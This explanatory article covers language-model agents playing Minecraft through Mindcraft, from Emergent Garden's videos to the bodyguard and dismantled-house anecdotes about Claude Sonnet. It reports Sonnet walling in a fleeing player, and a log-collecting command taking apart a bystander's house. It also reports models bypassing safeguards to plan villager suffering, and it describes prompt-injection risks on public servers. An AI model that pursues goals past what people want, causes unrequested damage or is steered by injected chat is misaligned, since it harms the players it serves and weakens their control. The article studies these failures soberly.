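# How Emergent Garden's Minecraft agents pursued goals and misbehaved

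## What are these videos, and how does a language model play Minecraft in them?

Emergent Garden is Max Robinson's YouTube channel about artificial life and artificial intelligence. Since February 2024 he has published videos in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, plays the computer game Minecraft. Players move through a world of cubic blocks, which they can dig up and use to build what they like. In survival mode they also have to make tools, find food and fight off monsters. Creative mode gives them unlimited blocks and removes the danger.

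The videos use Mindcraft, open-source software that Robinson and Kolby Nottingham created, according to its *Documentation*. The most detailed account of how it works is *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025), a research paper that Robinson co-wrote. Until then, people had used Mindcraft mainly for casual play. The researchers wanted a test bed for cooperation between agents, which are language models that run in a loop: each chooses an action, gets the result back and chooses again. They worked with a frozen version of the software, so the version in any one video may differ in its details.

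The channel's Minecraft videos include:

- 17 February 2024: *Playing Minecraft with ChatGPT*, which introduces Andy, the default Mindcraft character
- 16 November 2024: *How to Play Minecraft with AI (mindcraft tutorial)*
- 2 February 2025: *Good and Evil AI in Minecraft*
- 5 April 2025: *Vision and Vibe Coding*, an update on new features
- 10 May 2025: *Mindcraft Research Paper!*, on the paper by White and colleagues

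*AI Building Stuff in Minecraft* may also belong on the list. The website Premium Minecraft links to it directly above the first Andy video, and a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *AI agents build various things in minecraft*, quotes the description of what sounds like the same video, in which several models build ruins and blow up TNT. But neither page includes the channel's name. Robinson also still covers his older subject. *Evolving Brains in the Life Engine (5 Year Anniversary!)*, from August 2025, is about a simulator of evolving organisms, not Minecraft.

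### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in and produces text, so Mindcraft describes the game to it in words and turns part of its reply into movement.

A turn usually starts with a message, either a request that a player types into the game's chat or something another agent writes. The command !goal instead stores a standing goal, such as "build a village", and Mindcraft then prompts the model repeatedly, without further messages from anyone. In the command list that White and colleagues print, this is a goal "to endlessly work towards", and the entry gives no point at which the agent is finished.

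Mindcraft next assembles the prompt, the full text that the model reads. In the research version, it opens with the character's name, its task and some rules: be brief, act like a human player, issue a command at once instead of promising to do something, and "don't refuse requests". It then includes a summary of earlier events, the character's condition and inventory, an explanation of every command, and a few worked examples, which Mindcraft picks for their similarity to the current conversation. The recent conversation comes last.

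The model replies with chat, a command or both. A command starts with an exclamation mark and has its details in brackets, as in !collectBlocks("oak_log", 4). Mindcraft finds the command in the reply and runs the ready-made program for it. That program controls the character through *Mineflayer*, PrismarineJS's JavaScript library for making Minecraft bots, without using a mouse, keyboard or screen. When the action ends, Mindcraft adds a line or two of plain text about the outcome to the conversation, and the model takes its next turn.

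A log from the paper shows several consecutive turns in which an agent named Jill_0 had to cook with a partner, Andy_0. According to Jill_0's summary of earlier events, it already had a brown mushroom and a bowl, and needed only a red mushroom from Andy_0 to make a stew. Andy_0 reported handing one over. Jill_0 called the crafting command, which returned the recipe and a message that it lacked the resources. It then searched for a brown mushroom within 64 blocks, walked to one, picked it up and crafted the stew. The summary had probably been wrong about the brown mushroom, and Jill_0 found out only because the crafting command failed.

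Those summaries are the agent's long-term memory. Every 15 steps, the model condenses what has happened into a few lines, and the older conversation drops out of the prompt. Without this step, one model's success rate on the paper's crafting tasks fell from 36% to 12%. The prompt includes the task at every turn, but a passing remark such as "leave my garden alone" drops out with the older conversation unless the model includes it in the summary.

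Only one action runs at a time, at least in mindcraft-ce, a separately maintained copy of the software. *mindcraft-ce Local Implementation Insights* (2026), a set of notes by a programmer who studied that code for ideas for a separate project, describes a lock that prevents a second action from starting before the first ends, plus time limits and interruption checks for long actions. A player can also interrupt an action with !stop. When several agents share a world, Mindcraft slows or pauses their conversations while they are busy, so that their conversations don't get ahead of their actions.

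The model does not choose everything Andy does on screen. Mindcraft also has "modes", automatic behaviours that constantly check the surroundings and respond to them. The website of Lemonade Server, a program that runs language models on the user's own computer, gives instructions for connecting it to Mindcraft. The sample settings file for Andy in those instructions switches on modes for self-defence, hunting, picking up items and placing torches, among others. If Andy chases an animal, a viewer cannot tell from the picture alone whether the model or a mode started the chase.

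The name "Andy" refers to a settings file, not to one particular model. The file holds the prompts, the examples and the choice of model, and users can choose one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a dozen other suppliers. Two Andys may run on different models, so a mistake by one is weak evidence about how the other will behave.

### Ready-made commands and generated code

White and colleagues count 47 commands, some of which only fetch information while the others act in the game. The commands handle the fiddly parts of the game for the model. For example, to hand four oak logs to a player named Randy, a program has to find Randy, walk over, locate the logs in the inventory and drop four of them. The model only has to write !givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4).

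These commands are convenient, but each can express only what its designers allowed for. !collectBlocks takes a block type and a number, and gathers the nearest blocks of that type. It has no option to exclude particular blocks, so a model can spare them only indirectly, for instance by walking somewhere else first or by not using the command. The description of !attackPlayer that the model reads includes a reminder that this is "just a game and does not cause real life harm", presumably because some models would otherwise decline to use it.

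The ready-made commands don't cover building structures. !placeHere puts down a single block, and its description includes an instruction not to use it for structures. To build a house, the model calls !newAction with a plan in ordinary English. Mindcraft then sends a second prompt with instructions to write JavaScript and be "maximally efficient and task-focused", along with a list of functions the code may use. Mindcraft runs whatever the model writes and returns the output. The model can stop there or, if something went badly wrong, write more code to repair it. According to Mindcraft's setup instructions, users can assign the coding to a different model from the one that chats.

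Generated code lets the agent do much more with a single reply. A short program with a loop can place or remove hundreds of blocks in any pattern the model can describe in numbers. But generated code runs for the first time in the player's world, whereas a person wrote the ready-made commands in advance and could test them. The model also reads a result after each single command and can change course, but it may not learn of a mistake in generated code until the whole program has run.

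### Why code writing is off by default

The JavaScript the model writes runs on the user's computer, so Mindcraft ships with code writing switched off. To turn it on, the user must set "allow_insecure_coding" to true.

At the top of Mindcraft's setup instructions, the developers warn users not to connect an agent to a public server with coding enabled, because the code, though sandboxed (confined to a restricted part of the program), remains open to injection attacks. In an injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in text that the model will read. This is easy on a public server, where anyone can type into the chat and the chat goes into the prompt. A stranger might talk the agent into writing code that tries to break out of the sandbox and access the computer it runs on. The developers strongly recommend running Mindcraft inside a Docker container, a sealed-off environment on the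 same computer, before connecting to remote servers. They add that even this "does not guarantee complete safety".

Robinson raised the matter from the start. *Playing Minecraft with ChatGPT* has a 48-second chapter near the end titled "Dangerous Code (watch before running)".

Turning coding off protects the computer but does little to protect the Minecraft world. The agent will then have trouble building a house, but it can still take one apart block by block with !collectBlocks.

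### What the agent perceives

A human player sees the game as a picture, but a Mindcraft agent mostly reads short reports, most of which it has to request. !nearbyBlocks lists the blocks around the character, !entities lists the players and creatures close by, !stats gives the character's position, health and hunger and the time of day, and !craftable lists what it could make from the items it is carrying. White and colleagues chose this design to keep the prompts short and free of clutter.

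Such reports leave out much of what a person would see at a glance. The text describes oak logs the same way whether they form a tree or the corner post of somebody's cabin. A capable model could often infer the difference from the other blocks nearby or from a player's remarks, but it would have to look for those clues. It can also miss things because it never requested the information.

In April 2025 Robinson presented a partial remedy. An unsigned summary of *Vision and Vibe Coding* names two new commands, "look at player" and "look at position". White and colleagues, who list the first as still in development, explain that Mindcraft takes a screenshot of the game world and passes it to a model that can interpret images. The agent gets a still picture when it asks for one, not a continuous view. White and colleagues report that images made no dramatic difference to performance in early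 tests, though they had not evaluated the feature rigorously. They also cite earlier work in which thorough text descriptions often did better than pictures.

### Misalignment, literal-minded pursuit and side effects

Viewers have often described odd behaviour by Minecraft agents using terms from AI safety research. Three of these terms need defining, and one invented example can illustrate them all.

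A homeowner tells a new gardener that there must not be a single leaf on the lawn on Saturday. The gardener cuts down the maple, which lands on the rose bed, and the lawn has no leaves on it that Saturday.

The gardener's behaviour is literal-minded pursuit, because he followed the words of the instruction but ignored a limit almost anyone would have assumed, that the tree should stay. The crushed roses are a side effect, meaning damage that wasn't part of the goal but resulted from how he pursued it. Misalignment is the broader term for a system pursuing something other than what the people instructing it want. The homeowner wanted a tidy garden with a maple in it, while the gardener, who need not have meant any harm, worked towards a bare lawn regardless of the damage.

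Incompetence is different from misbehavior. If the gardener had raked all Friday and missed half the leaves, the gardener would have had the right aim but done the job badly. The two can be hard to tell apart in a Minecraft agent, because a wrecked wall looks the same whether the model disregarded the wall, had no information about it, or wrote a program with an error.

An instruction can easily leave out limits on how the agent should reach its goal, as Mindcraft's own test tasks show. In one of them, the agent starts with a wooden axe and has 300 seconds to "Collect at least four logs". White and colleagues explain that, for tasks of this kind, a program checks the agent's inventory for the required item. The program doesn't check where the logs came from, so an agent that pulled them out of a cabin would pass. Casual play doesn't have even that check, so the player has to notice what the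 agent has done.

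## What did the agents do in the channel's own videos, and what did their creator make of it?

The agents in Robinson's videos got into trouble mostly because they were bad at the tasks he gave them. They seem to have done their worst harm at his request, in an experiment on Minecraft's villagers.

The evidence is much better for the first video than for the later ones. Robinson wrote the description and chapter titles of *Playing Minecraft with ChatGPT*, and several viewers timestamped their comments. For most of the later videos, the written accounts are short, unsigned summaries. They don't quote Robinson at length and rarely give the wording of an instruction, so their version of events is unconfirmed.

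### Andy in survival mode, February 2024

In Emergent Garden's description of the first video, Robinson calls Andy "kind of an idiot, but occasionally smart" and invites viewers to watch the bot mine, craft, build, fight, talk and survive. He names ChatGPT as the model but doesn't give a version. It was probably GPT-3.5, since Mindcraft's early sample settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo and one viewer asked for a sequel with GPT-4.

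An unsigned summary of the same Emergent Garden video describes Andy joining Robinson and a collaborator on a private server to gather resources, make tools and fight off monsters. The summary calls the collaborator "Kobe", presumably Kolby Nottingham.

The survival chapter of the Emergent Garden video lasts 70 seconds, and viewers' comments give a fair idea of how it went. At 6:57 Andy announced in the chat that it was attacking a creeper, a monster that walks up to players and explodes. One viewer was amused that the message warned the human player, who hadn't noticed the creeper, but didn't help. The creeper exploded and Andy dropped out of the game, which another viewer compared to rage-quitting. By 7:13 Andy had rejoined and apologised.

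Robinson devoted a chapter of more than three and a half minutes to the failures and titled it "Andy is an idiot". A viewer commented that, fifteen seconds into it, Andy dug a hole to fight a creeper when it should have been placing a bed. Players use beds to skip the night, when most monsters appear, so placing the bed would have been more useful. It's unclear from the comment whether the model chose to dig the hole or an automatic behaviour interrupted it.

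Many viewers found all this charming. One praised the apologetic messages Andy sent after crashing or dying, and another laughed that it built "like a 3d printer". The only sinister Andy was invented by a commenter, who proposed a horror mod (an add-on to the game) in which the bot slowly turns on the player and says darker and darker things.

### The building contest, 2024

The video in which several models build things and set off TNT is very probably Robinson's. Premium Minecraft introduces the YouTuber Emergent Garden by name and then links to *AI Building Stuff in Minecraft*. The video discussed in *AI agents build various things in minecraft* matches that one in its details. It compares several language models in creative mode, Gemini does worst, and its maker's other videos are more about AI than Minecraft.

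The quoted description calls the video a test of the models' "ability to code, create, follow instructions, and problem solve". Premium Minecraft reported that OpenAI's GPT did best, Anthropic's Claude was close behind, and Google's Gemini struggled. One forum poster thought creative mode had made the test much easier and expected the same bots to have a lot of trouble in survival mode.

The description also includes the phrase "ruins in a false world". This could mean that Robinson asked for ruins, that the buildings came out looking like ruins, or that the TNT reduced them to ruins. The description's tone is light, and nothing in it suggests that the agents blew up anything he wanted to keep.

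### Good and evil villages, February 2025

Of Emergent Garden's videos, *Good and Evil AI in Minecraft* bears most directly on how agents pursue goals, but the only detailed account of it is an unsigned summary. According to that summary, the builders included Claude 3.5, OpenAI's o1 and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they worked by writing JavaScript and console commands. Console commands are typed instructions in Minecraft that can fill a whole region with blocks or create an animal from nothing, so an agent can do far more with them than by placing blocks by hand.

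The models built some spectacular cathedrals. But they also produced "overwhelming quantities of low-quality 'slop'" (slang for careless AI output), Claude in particular, and the slop gradually ruined the earlier work.

That is the one clear report of a side effect in any of the videos, since presumably nobody asked the models to cover good buildings with bad ones. Minecraft's fill command may have caused it. The command replaces whatever occupies the space unless the user adds an option to prevent it, so a model that picks its coordinates carelessly can put a wall through the middle of a cathedral. New buildings can also spoil an old one by crowding it. If Robinson had told a model to keep adding things, it was following his instruction, however badly, but if it carried on after finishing a job, it was going beyond its task. The summary gives only the result, not the instruction or the cause.

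Robinson then asked the same models to build houses and villages that would meet a player's practical needs. This task appears in the summary under the limits of the models' understanding of the world. Unlike a cathedral, which only has to look good from outside, a Minecraft house needs a way in and enough light to stop monsters appearing indoors.

Robinson next experimented with villagers, computer-controlled characters who live in settlements and trade with players. He gave the models a starter village and told them to maximise the villagers' benefit by expanding and improving it, while new villagers were added to the population. The game doesn't measure villagers' wellbeing, so each model had to decide what benefit meant and had no score to show when it had done enough. The summary describes the outcome as a utopia. It mentions none of the strange results that such an instruction seems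 to invite, such as a thousand villagers packed into a hall because more villagers means more benefit.

Robinson then reversed the instruction and told the models to maximise the villagers' suffering. They appear to have complied without much resistance. According to the summary, the experiment revealed "how quickly alignment safeguards can be bypassed". These safeguards are the training that leads models to decline harmful requests. One of the summary's topic labels is "PromptBypass", which suggests that Robinson may have had to reword the request for some models. The summary includes no count of refusals or comparison between models.

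This is weak evidence about how the same models would respond to a request to hurt people. Villagers are game characters, and killing game characters is an ordinary part of Minecraft, so refusing would arguably be a mistake. The rule in Mindcraft's prompt against refusing requests may also have made the models more likely to comply. The experiment does seem to show that a model able to plan a pleasant village can plan a miserable one just as well, and that which one it builds depends on the user's wording.

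Robinson appears to have drawn roughly that lesson. According to the summary, he closed by placing AI in a long line of powerful technologies whose effects depend on how people use them. He cited the wider debate over AI safety and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner known for rejecting warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. The citation doesn't establish that Robinson agrees with LeCun, because the summary omits which of LeCun's claims he used and whether he endorsed it. The summary's heading for this part of the video also describes AI as an "unsafe technology" and a double-edged sword.

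His argument fits the villagers well, since a person asked for the harm done to them. It fits the slop less well, because nobody was using the models to ruin cathedrals, and a well-meaning user would have ended up with the same mess.

### Vision and teamwork, April and May 2025

The next two videos are mostly about what the agents could do. In April, according to an unsigned summary of Emergent Garden's update, Robinson asked newer models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.5, to build pixel art and statues of creepers. The models then looked at screenshots of their work and tried to correct it, but they still struggled with spatial reasoning, which the summary treats as the main limit. They also wrote programs that turned blocks into animations, simulations and simple games, with only general direction from Robinson.

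In May he presented the research paper he had co-written, which includes measurements. White and colleagues gave teams of agents jobs in cooking, crafting and building from a blueprint, and split up the supplies or the knowledge so that the agents had to cooperate. On a building job, one agent might be able to handle only the stone and another only the wood. In a harder version of the cooking task, an agent that had to bake a cake might have only the recipe for a baked potato, and would have to ask its partner for the right one.

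Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in cooking, crafting and building. It succeeded in 64% of the cooking tasks and 47% of the crafting tasks, compared with 40% and 17% for GPT-4o. Its buildings scored only 0.36 on a measure of how closely they matched the blueprint, while GPT-4o's scored 0.31 and Llama 3.3's, from Meta, 0.19. Every model struggled with the more complicated tasks involving four or five agents, and performance dropped by as much as 15% when the agents had to explain detailed plans to one another. The researchers concluded that poor communication was the main bottleneck.

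The paper also lists the need to avoid undoing partners' work among the difficulties of the building tasks. So an agent that knocks out a teammate's wall fails at coordination in this test, even if each block it moved made sense from its own perspective.

The paper's outlook is more hopeful for large numbers of agents. It reports that groups with "various motivations" show signs of forming societies or cultures, but it doesn't test this and suggests it as a subject for future study.

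### One picture, several Claudes, July 2025

Two months later, Robinson ran a similar experiment outside Minecraft, on an ordinary computer. According to an unsigned summary of Emergent Garden's *The Chaos of AI Agents* (2025), he used command-line agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, which take typed requests, then run programs and edit files on the user's machine. A single agent would write a Python script that drew an image, inspect the image, and revise the script without a person checking each step.

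Robinson then had several Claude agents make one large picture of a city together. Each ran as a separate process. They communicated through shared files, including one called plan.txt, and through the picture itself, which each could inspect as it changed.

The summary describes the agents as "stumbling" through this task and through a period of open-ended exploration, but it doesn't describe a particular collision. Shared files do make one kind of accident likely. If two agents open the picture at the same time and each adds a tower, the second to save will erase the first one's tower. A plain text file, unlike Mindcraft, doesn't make agents wait for one another. It is unclear whether Robinson's agents lost work this way or simply drew a city that didn't fit together.

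Robinson contrasted the result with the future "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, apparently to question whether many agents working together add up to a superior intelligence. His doubt seems fair for mid-2025 agents, and it agrees with what White and colleagues had measured that spring. It isn't much of an argument against Amodei, who was describing systems that did not yet exist. The Emergent Garden video also discusses how usage fees and caps on the number of requests, which a large laboratory would not face, restricted what Robinson could try.

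### Incompetence, side effects and harm on instruction

Some of these episodes are easier to classify than others.

| Episode | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Creeper attack, 2024 | Andy failed to stop the explosion and dropped out of the game | Incompetence |
| Bed, 2024 | Andy dug a hole instead | Incompetence |
| TNT, 2024 | Agents set off explosives | Probably on instruction, with no known harm |
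| Slop, 2025 | New building ruined earlier work | Side effect |
| Villager suffering, 2025 | Models set out to make villagers suffer | Harm on instruction |
| Statues and pixel art, 2025 | Models had trouble with spatial reasoning | Incompetence |
| Team building, 2025 | Buildings fell far short of the blueprints | Incompetence |
| Shared city, 2025 | Agents stumbled over a joint task | Incompetence, possibly with side effects |

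Incompetence is the most common category and the best supported, by both the paper's measurements and the failures Robinson grouped under the title "Andy is an idiot". The slop partly belongs here too, because better builders would have done less damage. The agents do harm on instruction only once, in an experiment set up for that purpose. These proportions aren't reliable rates, because Robinson chose what to film and keep, and a bot digging a hole when it should be going to bed makes a better video than one collecting wood for an hour.

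The accounts of these videos don't mention any agent that protected a player to excess or gathered resources without limit, as in the widely shared stories of the bodyguard and the dismantled house. Emergent Garden's November 2024 tutorial came out the month after those stories began to circulate, but the summary of it covers only installation, the security risk of generated code, the files that define each bot's character, and rival projects.

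The closest match is at 5:40 in the first Emergent Garden video. A viewer quotes the narration as saying that Andy "will defend himself from hostile mobs", then describes the bot charging at some zombies and killing them before they could attack. Attacking first stretches the meaning of self-defence, but most human players treat zombies the same way, and Andy was protecting only itself. The video summaries could have omitted a short incident elsewhere, because each covers only four to six topics and at least one of the videos runs for more than forty minutes.

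## Where do the stories of the smothering bodyguard and the dismantled house come from?

The bodyguard story comes from an X user called @repligate, who, with several other people, put Claude on a Minecraft server in October 2024. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the house story later that month in his weekly AI newsletter, without naming the person who ran the server. @repligate's agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced with newer models. Mowshowitz wrote only "Claude Sonnet", but given the date, he almost certainly meant 3.5 too. Neither mentioned Robinson or his channel.

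### Opus and Sonnet on @repligate's server

@repligate is the pseudonym of someone who writes mostly about how language models behave. The Minecraft thread probably went up on 18 October 2024, a few days before Anthropic released an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, so it would describe the older version. Micael copied the text to a discussion forum, in *AI trying to play Minecraft*, and called it "interesting yet also somewhat disconcerting". Micael's next message there is consistent with the 18 October date, because it copies Anthropic's announcement that Claude could now operate a computer, which came out with the upgrade.

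The group used Mindcraft to connect two models, Sonnet and the older Claude Opus, to the server. Opus was "a harmless goofball" that often forgot to do anything in the game because it got carried away with role-play in the chat. Both models had the same software and the same world, so the contrast with Sonnet presumably came from the models. It doesn't show that Opus had better judgement, though, because an agent that mostly chats has few chances to do damage.

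Sonnet got to work as soon as anyone gave it a goal. If the players said they needed some gold, it would answer with something like "Understood, now focusing on objective to maximize gold acquisition". @repligate was conveying the tone of these exchanges rather than quoting the chat, so Sonnet may not have used the word "maximize". A player who needs some gold will eventually have enough, so if Sonnet did restate the request that way, it removed the upper limit. Mindcraft's !goal command, which sets a goal for the agent to pursue endlessly, may have contributed, but it's unclear from the thread which command the players used.

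According to @repligate, Sonnet was extremely effective at this. It wrote self-critical notes in a "diary", probably the running summary that a Mindcraft agent uses as memory, and changed its strategy when something didn't work. The players hardly ever saw it while it was gathering resources, but they knew where it had been from the holes it left in the landscape, which @repligate often fell into.

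The players also had a house with a chest, and Sonnet sometimes brought things back to it. It always smashed the windows to get in and out, and never used the door or went through the walls. @repligate guessed that the windows might be the path of least action, which is probably close to the truth, but Sonnet may not have chosen them. When a model tells a Mindcraft character to go somewhere, an ordinary route-finding program works out the steps. Such programs can account for the time needed to break a block, and glass breaks much faster than wood or stone. If the program also handled doors badly, it would pick the window every time. Sonnet would then be at fault only for not noticing the broken glass, and perhaps nobody had mentioned it to Sonnet.

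@repligate seems to have been most unsettled by the way Sonnet replied to the output of programs as if a living being had sent it, with remarks such as "Thanks for the stats". @repligate had seen this manner before, in an incident in which a Claude agent left the computer of Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, unable to start. The thread's conclusion is that Sonnet didn't seem to distinguish between the animate and inanimate parts of its surroundings. But Mindcraft puts the results of commands into the same conversation as the players' messages, and a model trained to be polite in conversation will tend to thank the sender of the last message, so the habit, though eerie, is weak evidence of what Sonnet took the players to be.

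### The bodyguard

The players asked Sonnet to protect them. It began teleporting from one player to the next every few seconds, scanning around each one and killing anything dangerous. @repligate found this disconcerting but very effective, and monsters were no longer a threat. Minecraft doesn't let ordinary players teleport at will, so whoever ran the server had presumably given Sonnet's character special permissions. Some of the killing may have come from Mindcraft's automatic self-defence behaviour, which would attack nearby monsters wherever Sonnet arrived.

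Then someone told Sonnet to protect @repligate in particular. Sonnet again replied "Understood" and wrote a program. As before, the program teleported Sonnet to the player and scanned for threats, but it also placed blocks around the player as a barrier. @repligate at first thought this was an attack and tried to run, but Sonnet followed and kept placing blocks.

The code isn't in the thread, but a program that behaves this way can be very short. It looks up the player's coordinates, places blocks around them, and repeats. If the player runs, the next pass places blocks around the new position. To the player, this looks like a determined pursuer, but the model may not have made any decisions since it wrote the program, and may not have been told that the player was fleeing.

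The barrier also made some sense. New Minecraft players often survive their first night by sealing themselves into a small space, because most monsters can't get through solid blocks. Sonnet's training data probably included plenty of advice to do this. But Sonnet didn't account for the fact that a player who needs protection also wants to keep playing.

The thread leaves out two details, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. @repligate wrote that Sonnet was "trying to surround me with blocks" but didn't say that it succeeded. The thread also doesn't mention anyone telling Sonnet to stop or using the Mindcraft command that interrupts an action. The story therefore fits both an agent that keeps walling somebody in after a clear order to stop and one whose program runs until somebody objects, and the first is much more worrying.

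The players had also at some point allowed Sonnet to write and run its own code, which Mindcraft disables by default. According to Micael's copy of the thread, Sonnet was terrifying "even before we gave it 'unsafe code execution' permissions". The barrier program presumably came after that change, but the holes and broken windows required only the ready-made commands.

### Fifteen jungle logs

The house story is much shorter, taking up a few sentences in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #87* (2024). Claude Sonnet was on a Minecraft server and needed wood to build a treehouse. It called collectBlocks("jungle_logs", 15), and the command took logs out of somebody's house until the owner noticed and told Sonnet to stop. Mowshowitz explained that the command "doesn't know the difference" between a house and a tree.

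He was right about the command. Suppose Sonnet calls it once to collect fifteen jungle logs while standing four blocks from a house with a wall made of them, five across and three high. The nearest jungle tree is ten blocks away. The command finds the nearest jungle log, which is in the wall, and Sonnet's character walks over, breaks it and picks it up. The character is now beside the wall, so the next search finds another log there, and this repeats until the wall is gone and the tree is untouched. Sonnet then receives a short message that it has collected fifteen logs, the same message it would have received if they had come from the tree.

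In this example, the model makes only one choice, at the start, and it looks routine. The same command would have done no harm if the character had been standing on the other side of the clearing.

The program couldn't have looked up whose logs they were, because Minecraft stores a log's type and direction but not who placed it. Only the model could have worked that out, from clues such as a door nearby. There is no record of whether Sonnet had any sign that the house was there, so we can't tell from this story how much of the blame belongs to the model and how much to the tool.

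Sonnet seems to have stopped when the owner told it to, since Mowshowitz wrote that the house was being turned into something else "until" the owner spoke up. This is the most reassuring detail in either story, and people who retell the house story tend to leave it out.

Mowshowitz himself didn't treat the incident as a grave warning. He put it under "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", his heading for cases where AI fails to be useful, rather than in the section of *AI #87* on the difficulty of aligning machines smarter than humans. In the table of contents he summed it up as "That's not a tree, that's my house." He also joked, more darkly, that the house was made of virtual atoms that Sonnet could use for something else. His readers would recognise the allusion to a well-known line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, about what a superintelligence might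 do with the atoms in human beings.

### Lazar's remedy

Mowshowitz also passed on the philosopher Seth Lazar's suggestion that, in cases that matter, people should require either a verifier or an agent that can itself recognise the "morally relevant features" of a new situation. A verifier would separately check what the agent is about to do. On the jungle server, it might have found that the fifteen nearest logs stood next to a door and some glass, held the command back, and asked the owner. The alternative is for Sonnet to notice the door itself and go to the tree.

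Mowshowitz thought that something like this would ultimately be necessary but that it "just raises further questions". He didn't list them, though some are easy to find. A fixed rule against taking blocks from buildings would have saved the house, but it would also hinder an agent that someone had asked to clear a ruin, and it wouldn't protect a tree that a player had planted as a landmark. A verifier that assesses each case on its merits avoids this problem but needs the same judgement that Sonnet failed to show. The condition "in cases that matter" also requires someone to know beforehand which cases those are, and few people would have picked collecting fifteen logs.

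The bodyguard would have been even harder to catch. A verifier that read Sonnet's program before it ran would have found a plan to protect a player from monsters. The player began to run away only after the program had started, so the verifier would have had to keep checking for as long as the code ran.

### How the stories changed

The house story soon circulated in a neater form, in which a player asks for wood and the AI chops down the player's treehouse because it is made of wood. In another variant, the player wants the wood for that same treehouse.

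In Mowshowitz's account, Sonnet was trying to build a treehouse and took apart an ordinary house. Nobody in his account asks for wood. He doesn't make clear whether the treehouse was a player's idea or Sonnet's, and he mentions the owner of the house only as the person who loses it. The retelling merges the person who gives the instruction with the person harmed by it. It also leaves out the command and the order to stop.

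These changes make the story about a different kind of failure. In the retold version, someone gets exactly what they asked for and regrets it, whereas in the reported version a bystander lost a house as a side effect of a project that may have had nothing to do with them. Because the retelling leaves out the command, listeners are also likely to picture an AI that looked at a treehouse and chose to chop it down for wood, which nothing Mowshowitz wrote supports.

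The bodyguard story has been retold more accurately. In the short version, a player asks for help staying safe and the AI tries to surround the player with walls, which is roughly what @repligate described. That version leaves out the chase and its likely explanation, a program that kept re-reading the player's position. It also leaves out that Sonnet was very good at killing monsters.

People now often tell the two stories as a pair, which suggests they happened on the same server. That is possible, since both involve Sonnet, several human players and the same month. But @repligate wrote that Sonnet never made holes in the walls of the group's house, which is hard to reconcile with an agent taking a house apart for its logs. If the server was the same, the dismantling involved a different house or happened on a later day.

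### What ties them to Mindcraft and the channel

The bodyguard story is directly connected to Mindcraft, because @repligate's thread links to the software's code. Mowshowitz doesn't mention Mindcraft in the story of the house, but it very likely involves Mindcraft too, because collectBlocks, followed by a block type and a number, is exactly how a Mindcraft agent asks for materials. The quotation isn't a perfect match, since Mindcraft commands begin with an exclamation mark and Minecraft's name for the block is "jungle_log", in the singular. Someone probably typed the line from memory instead of copying it from a log of the session.

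Neither account comes with a video, a chat log or any of the code that Sonnet wrote. @repligate's account is first-hand and fairly detailed, while the house story is a summary by someone who doesn't claim to have been there. There is no particular reason to think that either is invented, since Mindcraft easily allowed an agent to do everything they describe. But accounts like these are least reliable on the details that matter most for judging Sonnet, such as the exact wording of the instructions and what it knew at the time.

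Other people were also putting Claude into Minecraft that month, which helps to explain how the stories came to be attributed to a channel that had no part in them. Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion* (2024) described how the X user Adonis Singh used Mindcraft to run the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. Singh posted on 27 October that he had told it to build a massive mansion step by step, and that his computer had nearly crashed. The mansion had domes, arches and a decorated interior, and Tom's Guide reported no damage to anything else in the game. In *AI #88*, the next issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz wrote that the upgraded model "blows away" the old one at building cool things in Minecraft.

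Within about two weeks, at least two separate groups were using Robinson and Nottingham's software with nearly the same model, and the results ranged from a mansion to a player fleeing from a wall. Robinson was the one with a channel full of videos about the software, and in November he published a tutorial on using it. Someone who heard about the bodyguard or the house and looked for footage would very likely have found Emergent Garden. The stories probably became attached to the channel this way, though nobody seems to have documented this.

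## Are these episodes small-scale examples of misalignment?

The bodyguard story is a small example of misalignment in the broad sense, since Sonnet was working towards something the players didn't want. The house story may be another, but a crude command explains it almost as well. Neither is much like the catastrophe people have compared them with. Most of what goes wrong when language models play Minecraft is ordinary incompetence.

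### Bostrom's paperclips

In the first line of the Minecraft thread, as copied by Micael, @repligate called Sonnet "the closest thing I've seen to Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment". The thread ends with a description of Sonnet as "innocently and single-mindedly committed" to its objectives.

The name refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He argued that an artificial mind need not share human motives, so even a goal this arbitrary is possible, and a well-meaning team could install it by mistake. The machine would resist any attempt to change its goal, because a different goal would lead it to make fewer paperclips, and it would probably be powerful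 enough to succeed. It would then turn first the earth and later growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it would not need to hate anyone to do so.

Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The superintelligent will*. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence can have more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

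Sonnet resembles the paperclip machine in some ways. It apparently took a request for some gold as a goal to collect as much as possible, and it left the landscape full of holes without meaning any harm. The wall around @repligate is closer to a subtler danger in the 2003 paper, a "false utopia" that meets the stated goal but has lost something essential, since a player sealed in a box is safe from monsters but can't play.

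But Sonnet gave up its goals easily. When the players asked for protection, it stopped collecting resources and protected them. The agent in the house story seems to have stopped when the owner objected. Bostrom's machine would have treated both requests as threats to its goal. Nothing in either story suggests that Sonnet tried to gain power or to prevent anyone from interrupting it, the behaviors that make the outcome in Bostrom's argument a catastrophe rather than a nuisance.

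Bostrom also suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they meant by a request. Sonnet could probably have done this on a small scale. If somebody had asked it in the chat whether players enjoy being walled in, it would almost certainly have said no, but it doesn't seem to have considered the question while writing the program.

### A server that stays fun

The stories also prompted a proposal to turn Minecraft into a proper test of alignment. Researchers could apply an alignment technique to an AI, let it play with people, and see whether the game was still fun. Minecraft suits this because it has no fixed way to win, so an agent could play very well and still ruin the server for everybody else. A skilled but misaligned chess program is hard to imagine, because people only want it to win.

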